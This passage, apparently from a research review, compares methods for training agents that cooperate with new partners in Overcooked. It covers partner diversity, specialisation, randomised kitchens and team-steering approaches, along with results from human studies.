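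Simmons and colleagues then trained main-engine agents with four kinds of partner: the limited ones, FCP's, a jointly trained population, and a single partner that learned alongside the agent. With kinds of partner they hadn't trained with, agents trained with the limited partners did about as well as those trained with FCP's partners or the population, and all three did better than agents trained with a single partner. FCP agents scored 48 points lower with other kinds of partner than with their own, while agents trained with the limited partners scored 63 points higher. Much of that gain is misleading, because every agent did worst with the limited partners, so switching to any other kind was likely to raise the score.

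These results don't show which agent people would work with best. In a planned study that has ethical approval, 100 people will play alone and with all four kinds of agent, partly to test whether scores with simulated partners predict scores with people. Three of the methods scored almost the same with simulated partners, so if people do clearly better with one of those three, it will mean the simulated partners lack something important.

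## Why can a more diverse set of partners produce a worse teammate?

Hedayatian, Bhatt and colleagues, in the workshop volume *ToM4AI 2026*, tested whether training with more varied partners produces a better teammate in Overcooked. Of five agents, the one that trained with the most varied population did worst with new partners. It should have done best if variety helps by making it likely that at least one training partner resembles a new one.

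### The most varied population came last

The researchers built this population with a quality-diversity search similar to MAP-Elites. Each solution was a team of two cooks. The search sorted teams into 1,000 cells by how many onions and dishes they fetched and how many ingredients they put in the pot. All the teams started from one trained agent, and the search changed only the last layer of its network.

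The other four populations came from FCP, MEP, TrajeDi and Hidden-Utility Self-Play (HSP), with 36 partners each. The researchers then trained a new agent with each population, using the same learning method and six kitchens.

Variety was measured in three ways. Skill variance is how much the teams' scores vary. Event dispersion is how much the teams differ in the number of times they did each job. Each team is a point with one coordinate per job, and the measure is the logarithm of the volume that the points spread over. Joint dispersion is calculated the same way, but with the team's score as an extra coordinate.

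The researchers also tested whether each new agent had learned to predict what its partner would do. Halfway through a game, they swapped the partner for another from the training population. The swap should hurt an agent that has adjusted to its first partner. If a team earns 100 points with one partner throughout and 70 with a swap, the agent's partner-modelling score is 30.

| Population | Score with new partners | Partner modelling | Skill variance | Event dispersion | Joint dispersion |
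|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HSP | 0.51 | 32.81 | 14.32 | 8.61 | 9.22 |
| MEP | 0.47 | 9.82 | 16.97 | 6.65 | 7.50 |
| TrajeDi | 0.46 | 6.59 | 16.24 | 7.24 | 7.99 |
| FCP | 0.38 | 11.84 | 16.36 | 7.46 | 8.20 |
| Quality-diversity | 0.24 | −8.55 | 4.77 | 10.34 | 10.72 |

The agent from the quality-diversity population did slightly better after a swap, which suggests it played the same way with everyone. Hedayatian and colleagues conclude that a population is useful if it helps the learner infer what a partner will do, and that variety alone doesn't ensure this.

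They support this with rank correlations, which are 1 if two measures put the populations in the same order and −1 if the orders are opposite. The correlation with the final score was 0.7 for partner modelling, 0.3 for skill variance and −0.4 for both kinds of dispersion. This is weak evidence, because a random ordering of five populations gives 0.7 or more about 12% of the time. The negative correlations also depend on the quality-diversity population. Without it, the correlation for event dispersion is 0.2, and the one for partner modelling falls to 0.4.

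The comparison has other problems. The test partners came from a method similar to HSP, which probably helped the HSP agent. The partners in the quality-diversity population varied little in skill, and variety in skill mattered a great deal in FCP's own tests. Hedayatian and colleagues report how much these partners' scores varied but not how high they were, so the partners may also have played poorly. An agent that recognised a new partner within a few steps would lose little from a swap, so it could get the same low partner-modelling score as an agent that ignored its partner.

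The result is still a good counterexample to the idea that more behavioural diversity always helps. Zhang and colleagues' November 2026 study of CECP, their method for training agents with varied partners in many kitchens, contains another. They measured diversity by how much the partners' action probabilities differed in the same situations. The average was 0.43 for CoMeDi's partners, 0.34 for MEP's, 0.31 for FCP's and 0.30 for CECP's, yet the CECP agent scored highest with people. These averages can also hide near-duplicates. In Forced Coordination, the two most similar of MEP's eight partners had a divergence of only 0.005.

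### Why an agent might ignore its partner

Ignoring a partner can be much easier to learn than adapting to one. *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Ni, Stepputtis and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a signalling game. In each of 16 rounds, a sender sees a number from 1 to 4 and shows the receiver one of four letters. The receiver can guess the number, gaining 1 point if right and losing 1 if wrong, or pass for 0 points. The game then reveals the number. Each sender has its own code, such as A for 1 and B for 2.

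If each number has its own letter, there are 24 possible codes. A receiver that doesn't know the code loses half a point per guess on average (1/4 − 3/4 = −1/2), so it does better to pass. A receiver that always passes scores 0 with every sender. One that remembers what each letter meant, and passes only when it is unsure, can average about 13 points out of 16. But a learning program can't easily get from the first policy to the second, because remembering the letters gains nothing while it always passes, and it loses points if it starts guessing before it has learned to remember them.

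Ni and colleagues trained a single receiver with different numbers of senders and compared it with their own method, which trains several specialists and chooses among them during the game. The single receiver did about as well with a small pool of senders but fell behind as the pool grew. The researchers concluded that it had settled on one compromise policy for all senders.

1. Pair up partners from different training runs and group those that work well together. If two teams score 100 and 80 on their own, and the two mixed teams score 50 and 40, the similarity is (50 + 40)/(100 + 80) = 0.5.
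2. Train one specialist to work with each group.
3. For each group, train a network to predict a partner's next intention, such as picking up an onion. Train another network on all the groups together.
4. In a new game, start with a random specialist. Then switch to the specialist for the group whose predictions are closest to those of the general network.

In Overcooked, the method matched or beat a single learner in six of seven kitchens when the agents could see everything, and in all seven when they could see only part of the kitchen. Both the grouping and the choice of specialist contributed. However, the training and test partners were generated the same way, by giving each partner random extra rewards, and no people took part.

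Adding partners didn't make the single learner worse in Overcooked. When Ni and colleagues increased the pool from 5 partners to 75 in Counter Circuit, both the single learner and the specialists improved. The single learner improved less because its compromise policy kept it from getting the full benefit of the variety.

Other ways of designing the learner may also help it use variety. *Learning to Cooperate with Unseen Agent via Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2021) trained an agent to adapt during play, with 15, 30 or 45 partners but the same total amount of practice. The agent did better with new partners when it had trained with more partners, and worse when its training partners came from only one part of the range of behaviour. *ConventionPlay* (2026) trains an agent with partners that have limited abilities, so it has to explore what each partner can do. This approach can be combined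 with any method for creating varied partners.

### Partners worth learning from

Even a capable learner can't work out a partner's preferences if the partner doesn't have any. Charakorn, Manoonpong and Dilokthanakul (2024), in *Diversity Is Not All You Need*, therefore distinguish between the diversity of a population and the specialisation of its members. They use a version of Overcooked with several recipes. Diversity is the entropy of the recipes that the whole population cooks, and specialisation is higher when each team's own choice of recipe has lower entropy. Together they give the mutual information, which is how much knowing the team reveals about the recipe:

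*I* = *H*(recipe) − average over teams of *H*(recipe | team).

Suppose there are four teams and four recipes. If each team has its own recipe and always cooks it, the population's entropy is 2 bits and each team's entropy is 0, so *I* is 2 bits. If every team instead picks a recipe at random for each game, the population's entropy and each team's entropy are both 2 bits, so *I* is 0. The two populations are equally diverse, but a learner has a reason to pay attention to its partner only in the first.

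Specialists can still be bad training partners if they cooperate only with their original teammates. Charakorn and colleagues call this overfitness and measure it by how often partners fail with an ideal generalist. LIPO rewards partners for scoring low with one another, which produces varied but overfit specialists. CoMeDi's safeguard, mixed play, reduces overfitness but can make partners less specialised.

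SpecTRL trains new partners to score well with the old ones. To score well, a new partner has to nudge the old one towards cooperating, so it can learn the old partner's speciality without its bad habits. In one version, the new partner also copies some of the old partner's choices directly, which makes training more stable and preserves the population's diversity. According to *Diversity Is Not All You Need*, agents trained with these new populations were more robust than those trained with the original ones.

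Another approach is to look for partners that require different best responses from the learner. *Generating Teammates for Training Robust Ad Hoc Teamwork Agents via Best-Response Diversity* (2022) found that one existing method produced partners with only superficial differences in a game where agents earn rewards by reaching certain points. The paper's own method, BRDiv, took this approach and produced partners that went to all the rewarded points. Agents trained with these partners scored higher with new teammates in this game and one other.

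*Minimum Coverage Sets for Training Robust Ad Hoc Teamwork Agents* (2023) argues that the usual diversity measures have no clear connection to robust cooperation. It instead aims for a minimum coverage set, the smallest set of responses that contains a best response to every possible teammate. In the corridor example, people can walk in many ways, but the set contains only two responses, keep left and keep right. A population of partners is varied enough if some are best met by keeping left and others by keeping right, even if they are otherwise similar.

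### The fourth partner

Teiletche and colleagues, whose method, *PopGen*, uses a language model to generate partners, report a more positive result. They trained agents in Overcooked with one, two, three, four, six or eight distinct partners. Every population had eight members, with copies filling any remaining places, so all the agents had the same amount of practice. They repeated the test with five separately generated populations for each number of distinct partners.

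Adding the fourth distinct partner raised the average reward with new partners by 34%. Diversity, measured by differences between the partners' descriptions, rose from 0 with one partner to 0.51 with four, and then both diversity and average reward levelled off. The worst results improved sooner. With one or two distinct partners, every agent failed completely with at least one test partner. With three or more, the average score with the most difficult partner rose to as much as 39.

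The jobs the agents learned suggest why. The populations for self-play and FCP were mostly cooks that fetched onions, so agents trained with them almost never put an onion in a pot, even when a new partner left that job to them. The *PopGen* agent did a similar amount of each job on average, and changed jobs to suit its partner.

Teiletche and colleagues also stress quality and warn that incoherent partners can teach an agent habits that are useless or harmful with realistic partners. Their quality scores don't measure skill. A cook that fills pots but never starts cooking has a recognisable style but is still a terrible partner. They turned the same descriptions into players in two ways, and the players that followed their descriptions more faithfully produced better agents in all four games tested.

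All the partners in these tests were simulated, and Teiletche and colleagues say that a study with people is still necessary. Each test partner was a script with a clear role, much like *PopGen*'s own partners, so the tests may have favoured *PopGen*. Its advantage was also inconsistent across runs. In the main Overcooked comparison, *PopGen* averaged 31.2 with the most difficult partner, compared with 11.2 for CoMeDi, but the standard deviation of *PopGen*'s score over five runs was 44.6.

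### Varying the kitchen instead

An agent can also learn to work with new partners without any variety in its training partners. In *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025) trained agents by self-play in randomly generated kitchens, a method they call Cross-Environment Cooperation (CEC). It can draw on about 10<sup>17</sup> layouts. If *S*(*π*, *p*, *m*) is the score of agent *π* with partner *p* in kitchen *m*, the training goals compare as follows.

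| Method | Training goal |
|---|---|
| FCP | Average of *S*(*π*, *p*, *m*) over partners, in one kitchen |
| CEC | Average of *S*(*π*, *π*, *m*) over kitchens, with itself as partner |
| CECP | Average of *S*(*π*, *p*, *m*) over both partners and kitchens |

An agent that always trains in the same kitchen can learn to walk to the third square from the left and press a button. That rule is useless when the pot moves, so an agent that trains in many kitchens has to learn something more general, such as how to cook soup and keep out of its partner's way. In 100 new kitchens, agents trained in a single kitchen with FCP or E3T scored zero.

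Jha and colleagues then had 80 people play, half in Counter Circuit and half in Coordination Ring. CEC had never trained in either kitchen, but teams with CEC scored higher than teams with FCP agents that had trained there. The highest scores came from E3T, which trains by self-play with some random moves from the partner and learns to predict the partner's actions. People still preferred CEC. They rated it as more adaptable and less frustrating, and it bumped into them less often. Jha and colleagues suggest that adapting to people who use a poor strategy can lower the score.

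A criticism of Overcooked may explain why changing the kitchen helps with new partners. In *OvercookedV2* (2025), Gessler, Dizdarevic and colleagues used ordinary self-play training but added situations that might arise with an unfamiliar partner. Agents from separate runs then worked together well. The researchers concluded that most failures in the original game happen because agents end up in situations they have never seen, rather than because their conventions clash. They consider the game unsuitable as a test of zero-shot coordination. In their replacement, players have different information and chance events occur, so experience of every situation isn't enough for good coordination.

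This is a serious problem for the field, since Zhang and colleagues count over 700 papers that use Overcooked to study zero-shot coordination. A method can seem to have taught an agent to understand its partners when it has only given the agent practice in more situations. Random kitchens, random moves and half-trained partners all provide that practice.

Zhang and colleagues also tested CEC and CECP in a simpler game in which two agents earn points only by standing on the same one of two goals. CEC coped well with moved goals when its partners were familiar, but with unfamiliar partners and new goal positions it scored about half as much as CECP. Varying the environment therefore didn't remove the need for varied partners in a game where the two agents have to agree on a choice.

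CECP's partners come from six separate self-play runs. Jha and colleagues had already tried to combine varied partners and kitchens, but according to Zhang and colleagues, standard models didn't perform well. Without CECP's prediction task, agents from separate runs worked together noticeably worse.

The prediction task seems to help the agent keep track of whom it is playing with. A simple classifier could identify from CECP's internal activity whether a partner came from an early, middle or late stage of training, and it became more accurate as the game went on. The same test found no such information in CEC's activity. With human partners, the classifier's estimates loosely matched how much Overcooked experience the players reported.

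In the study with 73 people, CECP's lead over CEC was statistically significant. This is the best evidence from human studies that varied partners still help when the kitchens vary too. But CECP differs from CEC in both its partners and its prediction task, so the study doesn't show how much each contributed to the gain.

### Steering the team

If adapting to a partner's poor strategy lowers the score, a good teammate may sometimes need to lead. Sheng and Paleja (2026), in *Beyond Partner Diversity*, argue that training with varied partners doesn't by itself teach an agent which ways of working together are best. Their method, Influence-Based Team Steering (IBTS), has three stages.

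1. Train a pool of varied teams. Agents get extra reward for being different from other teams and for actions that make a useful follow-up by a teammate more likely, such as putting an onion where a teammate can reach it.
2. Train a network to recognise which team in the pool a game most resembles.
3. Train a new agent with members of these teams, and reward it when the game starts to look more like the play of a high-scoring team.

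For example, suppose a game seems equally likely to have been played by a team with a quality of 0.9 or one with a quality of 0.3, which gives an average of 0.6. If a few steps later the better team seems 80% likely, the average rises to 0.78 and the agent gets a bonus proportional to the increase of 0.18.

Thirty people tested IBTS against MEP and GAMMA. Ten each played with an agent, and the other 20 played in pairs with an agent as the third cook. Each group used three kitchens. The following table shows the kitchens with statistically significant differences.

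| Kitchen and team | IBTS | MEP | GAMMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pipeline, one person | 251.4 | 217.0 | 173.7 |
| Forced Coordination, two people | 479.1 | 435.1 | 423.0 |

Steering should help most in these kitchens, because different cooks must complete a chain of actions before anyone earns a point. In simulation, plain self-play scored highest in the two-cook version of Asymmetric Advantages, where an onion supply is close to a pot and rewards are easier to find. The human study was small. It also didn't test whether people can follow an agent's lead under time pressure, because the game waited for everyone to choose an action before moving on.

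### Which explanation fits?

Variety can fail when some partners leave the learner no way to succeed, as the saboteurs that block the plate dispenser do. A lack of skill doesn't explain these failures. FCP's agents benefited greatly from early partners that cooked very badly. A bad partner can still teach an agent to do more of the work itself.

Coverage of real partners explains much more. It accounts for why nobody put the onions in the pot and for the jump with *PopGen*'s fourth partner. It may also explain why the quality-diversity population failed, since that population covered many combinations of jobs whether or not any test partner would behave that way. *Improving Human-AI Coordination through Adversarial Training and Generative Models* (2025) notes that methods for increasing diversity still match real people poorly. But coverage can't be the whole explanation, because CooT did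 much better than HSP with people even though both learned from the same partners.

That difference came from the learner. The learner's ability to adapt also explains why Ni and colleagues' specialists gained more from a large pool, and probably why CECP needed its prediction task. Hedayatian and colleagues' idea that partners must be readable fits these results too, but a partner is readable only if it behaves consistently enough to be predictable and the learner can use the clues. Training Ni and colleagues' specialists with the quality-diversity population would help show whether the problem lay with the partners or the learner. If the specialists did well, the population was useful and the original learner had failed to exploit it.

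Together, coverage and the ability to adapt fit the results best. Neither differences in actions nor counts of jobs reliably predicted teamwork in these studies. Counting the different responses that partners require is more promising, because it leaves out differences that a teammate can safely ignore. This measure would still need to give more weight to the responses that human partners require. None of these studies has tested such a measure by training agents with many different populations and then having people play with those agents.
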